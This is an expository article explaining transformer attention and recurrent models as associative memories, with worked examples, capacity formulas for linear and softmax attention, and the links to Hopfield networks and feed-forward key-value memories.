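# Transformers as associative memories: key-value storage, capacity limits and the comparison with recurrent models

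## Keys, values, caches and recurrent states

An associative memory looks up values by content instead of by address, so a cue that resembles a stored key retrieves the value stored with that key. The attention layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, is an associative memory. It keeps a key and a value for every piece of text the model has processed, and it retrieves values by comparing a new cue, the query, with all the keys. Because it keeps every pair, the memory grows with the text. Recurrent models combine the pairs into a fixed-size set of numbers, which takes less memory and computation on long texts but limits how much they can retain. Some newer models use both kinds of memory. Researchers have spent several years working out how much a fixed-size memory can hold and how close trained models come to that limit.

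Content-addressed memory is much older than the transformer. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) added up products of key vectors and data vectors in a single matrix. In 1982, John Hopfield described a network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy.

### Tokens, vectors, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table learned during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors with 512 entries in its base model.

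The network compares two vectors by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product of (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 0) is 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. For vectors of a given length, the dot product measures how closely their directions match. It is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than a right angle.

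The token vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first mixes information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the only step at which one token can affect another, as Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*. Anything a transformer recovers from earlier in the text therefore has to come through attention.

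Inside the attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The token searches with its query, later queries are matched against its key, and the layer returns its value after a match. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare the arrangement to a book with an index, where the entries help a reader find a subject but only the pages explain it. Because keys and values are separate, training can make the keys easy to tell apart without disturbing the content of the values.

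A layer runs several such searches in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each search is called a head. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers. In many later models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer has fewer key-value heads than query heads.

### One attention step with three stored pairs

For the token at position *t*, a head computes the output

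$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $q_t$ is the current token's query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token *i*, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The fraction is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The sums stop at *t* because a model that generates text has no later tokens to look at.

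In this example, an attention head uses keys of four numbers and values of two, and it has reached the third token of a text. That token's query is (2, 2, 0, 0), and the head compares it with the keys of all three tokens, including the third.

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
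| 2 | (2, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 58.32, gives the weights. The output is 0.047 × (1, 0) + 0.936 × (0, 1) + 0.017 × (1, 1), or about (0.064, 0.953). This is close to the second token's value, (0, 1), with small contributions from the other two.

Most of the selectivity comes from the exponential. The second token's dot product is four times the first token's, but its weight is twenty times as large. Dividing by √*d*ₖ reduces this selectivity. Without the division, the scores would be 2, 8 and 0, and the second token would take 0.997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added it because dot products between vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and they suspected that a nearly all-or-nothing softmax makes the training signal too weak to adjust the network.

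### What the next token adds

When the fourth token arrives, the head computes a query, a key and a value for it. It appends the new key and value to its list, leaving the first three keys and values unchanged, and compares the new query with all four keys. Later steps don't use this query, so the head can discard it. With this list, called the key-value cache, the model does not have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text at every step. The model computes the entries for a prompt in parallel, then adds one entry for each generated token.

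In the example, the cache grows from 18 numbers to 24. If the fourth query is (2, 2, 0, 0) again and the fourth key is (0, 1, 1, 1), a weak match with a dot product of 2, the second token's weight falls from 0.936 to 0.89. Its key and value have not changed, but every new entry takes some share of the weight.

A full model repeats this in each layer and each key-value head. With $L$ layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer and $d_h$ numbers per key and per value, one token adds $2\,L\,n_{kv}\,d_h$ numbers to the cache. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that this takes 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Sharing key-value heads reduces the memory per token, but the cache still grows linearly with the length of the text. The work of reading the cache for each new token also grows linearly. Each head compares the thousandth token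 with a thousand keys, and makes about half a million comparisons over the whole thousand-token text.

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the cache as a short-term memory, which the system discards once it has finished with the text. The paper contrasts it with the feed-forward layers, whose weights hold longer-term associations and normally stay fixed after training. For example, the capital of France may be stored in the weights, but the name of a character who first appeared two pages ago has to come from the cache.

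### The same text in a state of fixed size

Instead of such a list, a recurrent model carries a fixed-size set of numbers, the recurrent state, and applies two rules at each token. One rule computes the new state from the old state and the token, and the other computes the output from the state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) define the whole class by these two rules in *Repeat After Me*. The definition allows any number of learned parameters and any amount of computation per update, and limits only what passes from one token to the next. If two different texts lead to the same state, the model will continue both in the same way, because the state is all it keeps of the earlier text.

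The two designs are more closely related than they look. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential in the attention formula with a plain dot product between transformed queries and keys. With this change, called linear attention, the layer no longer has to store a list of pairs. Instead, it can add the product of each new key and value to a running matrix and read that matrix with the query. For the small head above, ignoring normalisation and any change in key length, the matrix has four rows and two columns, so it holds eight numbers regardless of how many tokens have been processed. After a million tokens, the cache would hold six million numbers.

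Time and memory per generated token are then constant, however long the text. But the pairs now share the same eight numbers, so a query can also retrieve traces of other pairs whose keys overlap with it, an error known as interference. State space models such as Mamba, which update their state by a linear rule, also keep a state of fixed size, as do the recurrent networks that preceded the transformer.

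### Associative recall and its standard test

Associative recall is the task of returning the value that followed a key earlier in the same context. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, illustrate it with a sentence in which Maya leaves her notebook in the kitchen. A model performs associative recall if it later answers "in the kitchen" when asked about the notebook. If a text explains twice that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model can use the same ability to complete the second explanation from the first.

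Ordinary text makes a poor measuring instrument here, since a model may know the phrase from training. Researchers therefore use random pairs. In the sequence

A 6 B 3 C 7 B

the letters are keys, the digits are values, and the last B is a query. The right answer is 3. Nobody can learn it in advance, because every sequence draws its pairs afresh. A model that retained the three digits but lost track of which letter each belonged to would be right one time in three.

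The words "key" and "value" have two uses here. In the sequence, B is a key and the separate token 3 is its value. Inside an attention layer, each token has its own key vector and value vector. For the final B to retrieve the 3, the key vector at the 3's position must encode B and the value vector there must encode 3, so information about B must first move one position to the right.

Early versions of the associative recall test had one query per sequence, at a fixed position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that this was too easy. Gated convolution models, which also do without attention, solved it perfectly at most sequence lengths but still trailed transformers at recalling earlier phrases in real text. Real text requires many recalls in one pass, at varying positions and from a large vocabulary, so Arora and colleagues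 built these requirements into multi-query associative recall (MQAR). In its formal definition, at every position where the token has occurred before, the model must output the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

In practice the pairs come first and the queries after them. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with A 6 B 3 C 7, followed by the queries B, C and A scattered among random filler tokens. The correct outputs are 3, 7 and 6, and only the predictions at the query positions count. Experimenters can make the task harder by adding pairs or enlarging the vocabulary, but the query is still an exact copy of the key. In natural language the query is often only a paraphrase of the key, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, so an MQAR score measures exact lookup but not looser kinds of recall.

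### Three meanings of capacity

The number of key-value pairs a memory can hold depends on whether "hold" refers to the bits it keeps, its ability to pick out the right item, or how a model has learned to use it.

The simplest limit on a recurrent state's capacity comes from counting bits. Jelassi and colleagues consider a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes just under 16 bits, so the state can store about 2,000 tokens. No update rule can get around this kind of limit. It hardly matters for a key-value cache, which gains new bits with each token.

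Retrieval can fail even when an item is still stored in memory. If we change the first key in the worked example to (2, 2, 0, 1), it matches the query exactly as well as the second key does. The first two tokens then get a weight of 0.496 each, and the output is about (0.50, 0.50). The cache still contains the exact values (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the head returns neither. Gershman and colleagues argue that human memory fails mostly in this way, because the search can't find information that is present.

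Any count of retrievable pairs should also state how reliable recall must be. For a simplified Mamba layer, Koren and colleagues show that a state that grows in proportion to the number of pairs is enough for correct recall with high probability. Their guarantee of correct recall for every possible context uses a state that grows with the square of that number.

For both transformers and recurrent models, a proof that some setting of the weights solves a task does not show that training will find it. Jelassi and colleagues warn that a recurrent model with ample room for a text may never learn to store it. In a similar case, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer of linear attention, at the size used in their language models, on MQAR itself, and it learned to retrieve thousands of pairs. Ordinary training on text did not reliably teach a full model with such layers to copy from its own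 context, though a comparable softmax model did learn to.

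## How many pairs one matrix can hold

Linear attention keeps a single matrix in place of a growing list of keys and values. The number of pairs this matrix can hold depends on how accurately the model has to recover the values. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the limit is 128 pairs if the model must recover every value exactly, and more than a thousand if it only has to pick the right value from a known list.

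### Storing pairs in a sum

To store a pair, the memory multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key. The products form a matrix called the outer product, with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. Adding the outer products of all *N* pairs gives the memory

$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j k_j^{\top}$$

Kohonen's 1972 memory was a sum of this kind. Linear attention builds the same sum one token at a time, apart from normalisation and any transformation of the keys. To retrieve a value, it multiplies *S* by the query, taking the dot product of the query with each of its rows.

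The softmax example in the previous section had three pairs, with keys (1, 0, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 2) and values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their outer products add up to a matrix with rows (2, −1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 1, 2). Reading this matrix with the second key gives (4, 9) instead of the stored value (0, 1).

The discrepancy has a simple structure. When the query is a stored key $k_i$, the output splits into two parts:

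$$S k_i=\underbrace{v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)}_{\text{interference}}$$

The signal is the correct value multiplied by the squared length of its key. The interference is the sum of all the other values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query. In the example, the second key has a squared length of 9, so the signal is (0, 9). The first key has an overlap of 4 with the second, so it adds (4, 0) to the interference. The third key is at right angles to the second and adds nothing.

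| Key used as query | Signal | Interference | Output | Output ÷ squared key length | Nearest stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | (3, 7) | (9, 7) | (1.50, 1.17) | (1, 1), wrong |
| 2 | (0, 9) | (4, 0) | (4, 9) | (0.44, 1.00) | (0, 1), right |
| 3 | (6, 6) | (3, 0) | (9, 6) | (1.50, 1.00) | (1, 1), right |

The matrix returns none of the three values exactly. But a system that had a list of the three possible values and chose the one nearest to each output would get two of the three right.

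Interference would vanish if all the keys were at right angles to one another, but at most $d_k$ keys of $d_k$ numbers can be, which is four in the example. When keys overlap, a matrix other than the plain sum can sometimes still return every value exactly. Each row of the matrix has four adjustable numbers and must satisfy one equation per pair, so some matrix returns all three values in the example. With five pairs, there are more equations than unknowns, and in general no solution exists. Exact recall of arbitrary values therefore stops at $N=d_k$, however the matrix is built.

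### Interference between random keys

In practice, keys that share a matrix are unlikely to be at exact right angles. To estimate the interference, Zhong and colleagues assume that every entry of every key and value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They compare the squared length of the interference with that of the signal.

A key's dot product with itself is a sum of $d_k$ squares that average 1 each, so it is about $d_k$. The signal's squared length is therefore about $d_k^2\,\|v\|^2$, where $\|v\|$ is the typical length of a value.

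The dot product of two different keys is positive as often as negative. It averages zero, but its square averages about $d_k$, so each of the other pairs adds about $d_k\,\|v\|^2$ to the squared length of the interference. These contributions simply add up, because the values point in unrelated directions and their cross terms average out. With *N* pairs in the memory, the noise-to-signal ratio is then about

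$$\frac{N\,d_k\,\|v\|^2}{d_k^2\,\|v\|^2}=\frac{N}{d_k}$$

For keys of 128 numbers, 13 pairs give a ratio of 0.1, and the interference is about a third as long as the signal. At 128 pairs the two are equally long, and at 1,280 pairs the interference is more than three times as long as the signal.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that reliable recall from the plain sum requires the number of pairs to stay around or below $d_k$. They give this as a reason why models with linear attention often do badly at precise retrieval from long texts. The calculation is sound for random keys, but it measures how closely the output resembles the stored vector, and a model can often work with a much weaker resemblance.

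### Reproducing a value or choosing it from a list

A language model chooses a token by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The right token only has to score higher than the others, so the final vector doesn't have to be an exact copy of the stored one. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) use this difference between exact recall and scoring highest to explain why some papers put the capacity of a matrix near *d* and others near *d*², where *d* is the length of both keys and values. Hopfield's network has the smaller capacity because it has to restore every entry of a pattern. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that it can store about 0.14*d* patterns.

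Choosing from a list is easier because the interference spreads over *d* directions, and only the part along a candidate's own direction affects its score. Suppose a matrix with *d* = 128 stores 1,160 random pairs. By the ratio above, the interference is about three times as long as the signal, so the output looks very little like the stored value. But along any one direction, the interference is typically only 3/√128, or about 0.27, times the length of the signal. The right candidate therefore scores about 1 and a typical wrong one about 0, each give or take 0.27.

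In general, interference of relative length $\sqrt{N/d}$ has a component of only about $\sqrt{N}/d$ along a single direction. This component stays small as long as *N* is well below *d*², whereas reproducing the whole vector accurately requires *N* to be well below *d*.

This larger capacity relies on a list of candidate vectors stored outside the matrix. A list of 1,160 vectors with 128 entries each takes about 148,000 numbers, nine times as many as the matrix. A language model already stores its vocabulary vectors, so it can use them as the list without extra storage. If the stored values are new vectors that are not on any list, the limit near *d* still applies.

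### The strongest of many competitors

A wrong value may score low on average, but among a thousand wrong values, the highest-scoring one can still outscore the correct one. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, calculated exactly how much this reduces the number of pairs a matrix can hold. They used random normal keys and values, scaled to a length of about 1, and required top-1 retrieval, meaning that each of the *N* keys must give its own value the highest score.

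A short estimate for one typical query leads to the right formula. The correct score is about 1, and the wrong scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/d$. The largest of *N* independent normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The strongest competitor therefore reaches the correct score when

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{d}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}=1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d^2=2N\ln N$$

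With *d* = 128, this happens at about 1,160 pairs. The wrong scores then have a standard deviation of 0.27, and the highest is typically 3.76 standard deviations above zero, or almost exactly 1.

Top-1 retrieval has to work for every key, though, including those with unusually large interference. In the plain sum of outer products, interference disturbs the correct score as well as the wrong ones. The gap between the correct score and any one competitor averages 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{N}/d$. There are about *N*² such gaps, one for every key and competitor, and all of them have to be positive. The same rule for the largest of many draws gives $d^2=8N\ln N$, and Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum succeeds when $d^2$ is above this value. For *d* = 128, that means about 350 pairs.

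Other matrices can close the gap between 350 and 1,160. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the critical value of $d^2/(N\ln N)$ is 2 when the matrix may depend on the pairs in any way. As *N* and *d* grow, the probability that some matrix retrieves every pair approaches one if the ratio stays above 2 and zero if it stays below 2. The first version of the paper only conjectured this value, and a revision in August 2026 proved it, with ChatGPT assisting on both halves of the argument.

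For ratios above 2, the proof sets aside a small fraction of the coordinates and stores all the pairs in the rest as a plain sum. Most keys then retrieve their values with some margin. The reserved coordinates hold corrections for the remaining keys, which are so few that their corrections hardly interfere with each other.

For ratios below 2, the proof has to rule out every matrix. If a matrix *W* retrieves all the pairs, the score difference $(v_i-v_j)\cdot Wk_i$ is positive for every key *i* and every competitor *j*. Barnfield and colleagues show that, with high probability, there are positive weights for which the weighted sum of these differences is zero for every *W*. A sum of positive numbers with positive weights cannot be zero, so in that case no matrix can retrieve all the pairs.

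### The same threshold by another route

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently arrived at the same number in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. They studied a decoupled version of the problem, in which each key has its own random list of candidates. The original problem is difficult because all the keys share one list, so success with one key is not independent of success with another.

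In this version, a counting argument gives the form of the law. A matrix chosen without looking at the pairs ranks each key's own value first with probability 1/*N*. All *N* keys succeed with probability $(1/N)^N$, or $e^{-N\ln N}$. A matrix has *d*² adjustable numbers to overcome these odds, so the capacity should be reached when $N\ln N$ is some fixed fraction of *d*². Giorlandino and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate that this fraction is 1/2, the same threshold as $d^2=2N\ln N$, and later proved it.

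They also trained matrices by gradient descent and examined the scores to see how the best matrices outperform the plain sum. The highest wrong score is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, measured in standard deviations of the wrong scores. A well-trained matrix puts every correct score just above this level and keeps the correct scores close together. With the plain sum, the correct scores vary by a full standard deviation, so their average has to be around $\sqrt{8\ln N}$, twice as high, for even the lowest to exceed the highest wrong score.

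A matrix of lower rank can still store most of this number of pairs. If the matrix is the product of two thinner matrices with an inner dimension of *d*/2, the limit for $N\ln N/d^2$ falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. With an inner dimension of *d*/4, it falls to 0.31. Giorlandino and colleagues proved these limits for the decoupled problem. For the original problem, they proved that a matrix can store these numbers of pairs, but not that it can't store more.

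Both groups assumed random vectors. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the threshold for the best matrix also holds for normally distributed vectors with correlated entries, provided the vectors still vary in all *d* directions, because the matrix can undo the correlation. Neither theorem covers keys that fall into tight clusters, as the keys of near-synonyms might.

### How far the formula is off at realistic sizes

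The threshold applies in the limit of very large matrices, and real ones approach it slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the largest number of pairs that trained matrices could retrieve without error, for *d* between 24 and 512, and found that it was higher than the formula predicts. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ln N$, which is slow because doubling *N* from 1,000 to 2,000 raises $\ln N$ only from 6.9 to 7.6. Extrapolating the measurements to infinite *d* gave a value of 0.50 ± 0.01 for $N\ln N/d^2$, in agreement with the theory.

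Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula,

$$d^2\approx N\,(2\ln N-3\ln\ln N)$$

They derived the second term from a simplified model, and their simulations gave a coefficient of −2.97, close to the formula's −3. At *d* = 128, the formula gives a capacity of about 1,830 pairs instead of 1,160. This figure is rough because the conjecture does not specify the smaller terms, but the measurements also show that 1,160 is too low for a matrix of this size.

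### Accepting a place near the top

The logarithm in the formula comes entirely from requiring the right value to score higher than every other value. If *N* grows in proportion to *d*² alone, no matrix can meet this requirement for all keys. The right values may still rank near the top, which can be enough inside a network because later layers can narrow down the candidates.

Barnfield and colleagues analyse a softer requirement, in which the right value must score higher than the average of its strongest competitors, for instance the top 15 per cent. Any value that does so must rank within the top 15 per cent. They chose the average because it makes the search for a good matrix a convex problem, which has no false optima. Under this requirement, the capacity is a fixed multiple of *d*². Their formula gives 0.29*d*² for the top 15 per cent and 0.12*d*² for the top 1 per cent, with the requirement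 met for all but a vanishing fraction of keys. In simulations with *d* = 400 and *d* = 600, the measured transition was close to the predicted one.

The matrix that meets this requirement again has the advantage of more even results across keys. At the limit for the top 15 per cent, the theory predicts that nearly every right value outranks at least 94 per cent of its competitors. With the same number of pairs, the plain sum does slightly better for a typical key, whose value outranks about 97 per cent. But its results vary much more between keys, and for one key in ten the right value outranks less than about 71 per cent.

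The following table applies each standard to a matrix with *d* = 128, which has 16,384 entries. All the figures are for random keys and values, and those in the last four rows come from formulas for very large matrices.

| What the memory must do | Matrix | Limit | Pairs at *d* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return values with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1 | Plain sum | *N* = *d*/10 | 13 |
| Return every value exactly | Best possible | *N* = *d* | 128 |
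| Rank every right value first | Plain sum | *d*² = 8*N* ln *N* | 350 |
| Rank every right value first | Best possible | *d*² = 2*N* ln *N* | 1,160 |
| Beat the average of the top 1% of competitors, for nearly all keys | Best possible | *N* = 0.12*d*² | 2,020 |
| Beat the average of the top 15% of competitors, for nearly all keys | Best possible | *N* = 0.29*d*² | 4,820 |

The smallest and largest figures differ by a factor of more than 350, although the size of the matrix is the same throughout.

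### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

The same analysis applies to a model's trained weights. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix, sets all negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by a second weight matrix. The middle step is the ReLU function. Without constant terms, the whole layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\max(0,\;k_i\cdot x)$$

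where $k_i$ is row *i* of the first matrix, $v_i$ is row *i* of the second, and *m* is the number of hidden units. Written this way, the layer is an associative memory. The input *x* is the query, and each hidden unit contributes its value in proportion to how well its key matches. Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in 2021 in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

For random keys, the ReLU rule halves the interference, because about half of the wrong keys have a negative dot product with the query and the layer drops them. The right key's dot product is positive and passes through unchanged. Zhong and colleagues obtain a noise-to-signal ratio of $N/(2d_k)$, where $N$ is now the number of hidden units. In the standard transformer design, $N$ is four times the length of the input vector, so the ratio would be 2 if the keys were random and each unit held one separate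 item. That would be too much noise to copy a vector exactly. The exponential rule of softmax attention suppresses wrong keys far more strongly.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that tolerating this noise may let the layer pack more knowledge into a fixed number of weights, because a loose matching rule lets unrelated facts share the same hidden units. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic replaced ReLU with a more selective function. Individual hidden units became easier to interpret, but the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. This result fits the hypothesis, but the experiment tested only one change to one type of model, and the score could have dropped for other reasons.

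### How many facts the weights can store

If each hidden unit held one fact, a layer could store only *m* facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that letting facts share hidden units raises this to about *m* × *d*, up to logarithmic factors, which is proportional to the layer's 2*md* weights. In their construction, the first matrix is random, so every fact activates many hidden units to different degrees. For each unit, the second matrix stores a sum of the answers to all the facts, each weighted by a polynomial function of how strongly its input activates that unit. When the layer reads out an answer, each stored answer is weighted by a power of the overlap between its input and the current one. If that power is a cube, an overlap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.001, and an exact match still gives a weight of 1.

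Nichani and colleagues then put such memories inside a small transformer. Each text in their task contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", at random positions among meaningless filler tokens. The model must find both and give the answer for that combination. With *S* subjects and *R* relations, there are *S* × *R* facts to memorise.

They proved that one layer can answer every question correctly if it has about as many attention weights, or about as many feed-forward weights, as there are facts, again up to logarithmic factors. The attention part also needs a minimum size to separate the subject and the relation from the filler.

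Nichani and colleagues searched for the largest set of facts that a trained model could answer with at least 99 per cent accuracy. This number grew linearly with the total number of weights, across models of many shapes. With a fixed set of 1,024 facts, a model could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer with more attention weights, and vice versa. Facts are therefore not tied to the feed-forward layers, even though the key-value reading suits those layers especially well. Nichani and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li had already observed near-linear growth in transformer language models trained on synthetic facts.

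Measured in bits, no storage scheme can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. A model that answers *N* independent questions without error, each with *M* equally likely answers, must contain at least $N\log_2 M$ bits, by the same kind of count that limits a recurrent state. At the top-1 threshold, $N\ln N=d^2/2$, which converts to $N\log_2 N\approx 0.72\,d^2$ bits. For large *d*, the best possible matrix therefore stores about 0.72 bits of association per entry, when the keys and the list of values come from outside the matrix. A 128 × 128 matrix with 1,160 pairs holds about 11,800 bits in 16,384 entries.

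### Learning facts and reading a text

Training and reading fill a matrix in different ways. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent, on a simple objective that rewards a high score for each right answer, already produces the plain sum of outer products. Further training can adjust all the associations together, and in experiments by Giorlandino and colleagues, matrices trained this way stored far more associations than the plain sum.

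Nichani and colleagues proved that, during training, a simplified transformer with linear attention first learns to use the relation and ignores the subject. At that stage, it names the capital of a random country when asked for the capital of France. In their experiment, the error plateaued during this stage, then fell to zero as the model learned the individual facts. They saw a similar plateau with softmax attention, and they regard these plausible but wrong answers as a form of hallucination.

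The weights hold what the model learned in training, whereas a recurrent state, like a key-value cache, holds only the current text. The state must store each pair as it appears and cannot go back to earlier tokens. Linear attention therefore uses the plain sum, whose limit at *d* = 128 is 350 pairs for top-1 retrieval, not 1,160. The delta rule recovers some of the difference by correcting what the state already holds before adding a new pair.

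## Softmax attention as a memory that keeps every pair

Softmax attention is also a sum of outer products, but with much longer key vectors than those the model computes. The longer keys overlap far less, so the memory can hold many more pairs before interference hides the signal. For random keys of 128 numbers, the interference becomes as large as the signal at about 900 million pairs, compared with 128 for linear attention. The matrix needed to store this sum would be impractically large, so a transformer keeps the pairs themselves in its key-value cache and computes the matches one by one.

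### Writing an exponential as a dot product

Where linear attention scores a key by its dot product with the query, $k\cdot q$, softmax attention uses $\exp(k\cdot q/\tau)$, with $\tau$ normally equal to $\sqrt{d_k}$. The exponential is a dot product too, between longer vectors. The square of a dot product shows why. For vectors with two entries,

$$(k_1q_1+k_2q_2)^2=k_1^2q_1^2+2\,k_1k_2\,q_1q_2+k_2^2q_2^2$$

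which is the dot product of $(k_1^2,\sqrt2\,k_1k_2,k_2^2)$ and $(q_1^2,\sqrt2\,q_1q_2,q_2^2)$. In the same way, the *m*-th power of $k\cdot q$ is a dot product of two vectors that contain every product of *m* entries. The exponential is a weighted sum of all the powers, $e^x=1+x+x^2/2!+x^3/3!+\dots$, so $\exp(k\cdot q/\tau)$ is the dot product of two very long vectors, $\phi(k)$ and $\phi(q)$. A matching function of this type is a kernel.

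Zhong and colleagues use this identity to give softmax attention the same form as linear attention:

$$\sum_i v_i\,\exp(k_i\cdot q/\tau)=\Big(\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi(q)$$

Softmax also divides the result by the sum of the scores. The same matrix can supply this sum if every value has an extra entry equal to 1.

In the example with three pairs, linear attention retrieved the wrong value for the first key. Softmax attention with the three keys as queries returns about (0.77, 0.37), (0.09, 0.92) and (0.96, 0.82). The nearest stored values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the correct values for the three keys.

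In principle $\phi(k)$ has infinitely many entries, but Zhong and colleagues observed in experiments that limited numerical precision cuts the series off at about the seventh or eighth order. This cutoff can only apply to moderate scores, because an exact match between random keys of 128 numbers has a scaled score of about 11.3, and the terms up to the eighth order make up only a fifth of $e^{11.3}$.

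Even a series that stops at the seventh order has about 140 billion distinct products for a key of 128 numbers. If the values also have 128 numbers, the cache would be smaller than the matrix until the text reached about 70 billion tokens.

### Interference between exponential matches

As in the calculation for linear attention, keys and values are random and normally distributed, and the query is an exact copy of one stored key. Its dot product with any other key therefore has mean 0 and variance about $d_k$.

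For a normal variable *x* with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the average of $e^{ax}$ is $e^{a^2s^2/2}$. Setting $a=2/\tau$ shows that the squared score of a wrong key averages $\exp(2d_k/\tau^2)$. The right key's dot product with itself is about $d_k$, so its squared score is $\exp(2d_k/\tau)$. With *N* pairs, the ratio is

$$\frac{N\exp(2d_k/\tau^2)}{\exp(2d_k/\tau)}=\frac{N}{\exp\!\big(2(\tau-1)\,d_k/\tau^2\big)}$$

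With $\tau=\sqrt{d_k}$, the exponent simplifies to $2(\sqrt{d_k}-1)$. For $d_k=128$ it is 20.6, and the ratio reaches 1 at $N\approx 9\times10^8$. The required key length grows only with the square of $\ln N$, so about 63 numbers per key would be enough for a million pairs at a ratio of 1.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that this precision lets softmax attention split a layer into many heads with short keys, whereas linear attention gains more from longer keys. They found support for this idea in a preliminary experiment.

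The 900 million figure is very sensitive to the assumptions, because softmax exponentiates any error in the scores. The squared length of a random key with 128 numbers typically differs from its average of 128 by about 16. For a key with a squared length of 112, the ratio already reaches 1 at about 70 million pairs.

An inexact query harms retrieval much more. Suppose the query has the typical length but a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the right key, so their dot product is half that of a perfect match. The ratio then reaches 1 at about 11,000 pairs.

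### Hopfield networks with steeper energies

Researchers also reached softmax attention by a different route, as they looked for ways to store more patterns in a Hopfield network. In the original network, each pattern has *d* entries of +1 or −1 and serves as both key and value. The network starts from a damaged copy and changes one entry at a time whenever the change lowers an energy. Apart from scale and constants, the energy of a state *s* is

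$$E(s)=-\sum_i (k_i\cdot s)^2$$

The energy is low when *s* closely matches a stored pattern, so the changes tend to move *s* towards one. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) describes a simulated network of 400 units that stored 18 random patterns. Given one of these patterns with 28 per cent of its entries flipped, the network restored it completely.

The network can store about $0.138d$ random patterns, and at that capacity about 1.5 per cent of the entries in a recalled pattern are wrong. If a given pattern must be recalled without any errors, the capacity falls to about $d/(2\ln d)$.

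In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square in the energy with a higher power *n*, which favours one close match over many weak ones. Changing one entry of a correctly recalled pattern changes that pattern's term in the energy in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$. An unrelated pattern has an overlap of only about $\sqrt d$, so its term changes in proportion to $d^{(n-1)/2}$. These changes have random signs, and for *N* patterns they add up to about $\sqrt N\,d^{(n-1)/2}$. The network can therefore store a number of patterns proportional to $d^{\,n-1}$.

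The kernel view gives the same growth. The force on each entry depends on the slope of the energy, and this slope contains the overlap raised to the power $n-1$. That power corresponds to keys with about $d^{\,n-1}$ entries. Since the plain sum can hold a number of pairs proportional to the length of its keys, the number of pairs also grows as $d^{\,n-1}$.

In *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, Ota and Taki (2026) calculated the constants in these capacities. For the fourth power, the limit is about 0.0132*d*³ if a few wrong entries are acceptable. They also found that errors in the original network's state feed back into the interference, which reduces its capacity from 0.64*d* to 0.138*d*. For the higher even powers they studied, this feedback vanishes as the network grows.

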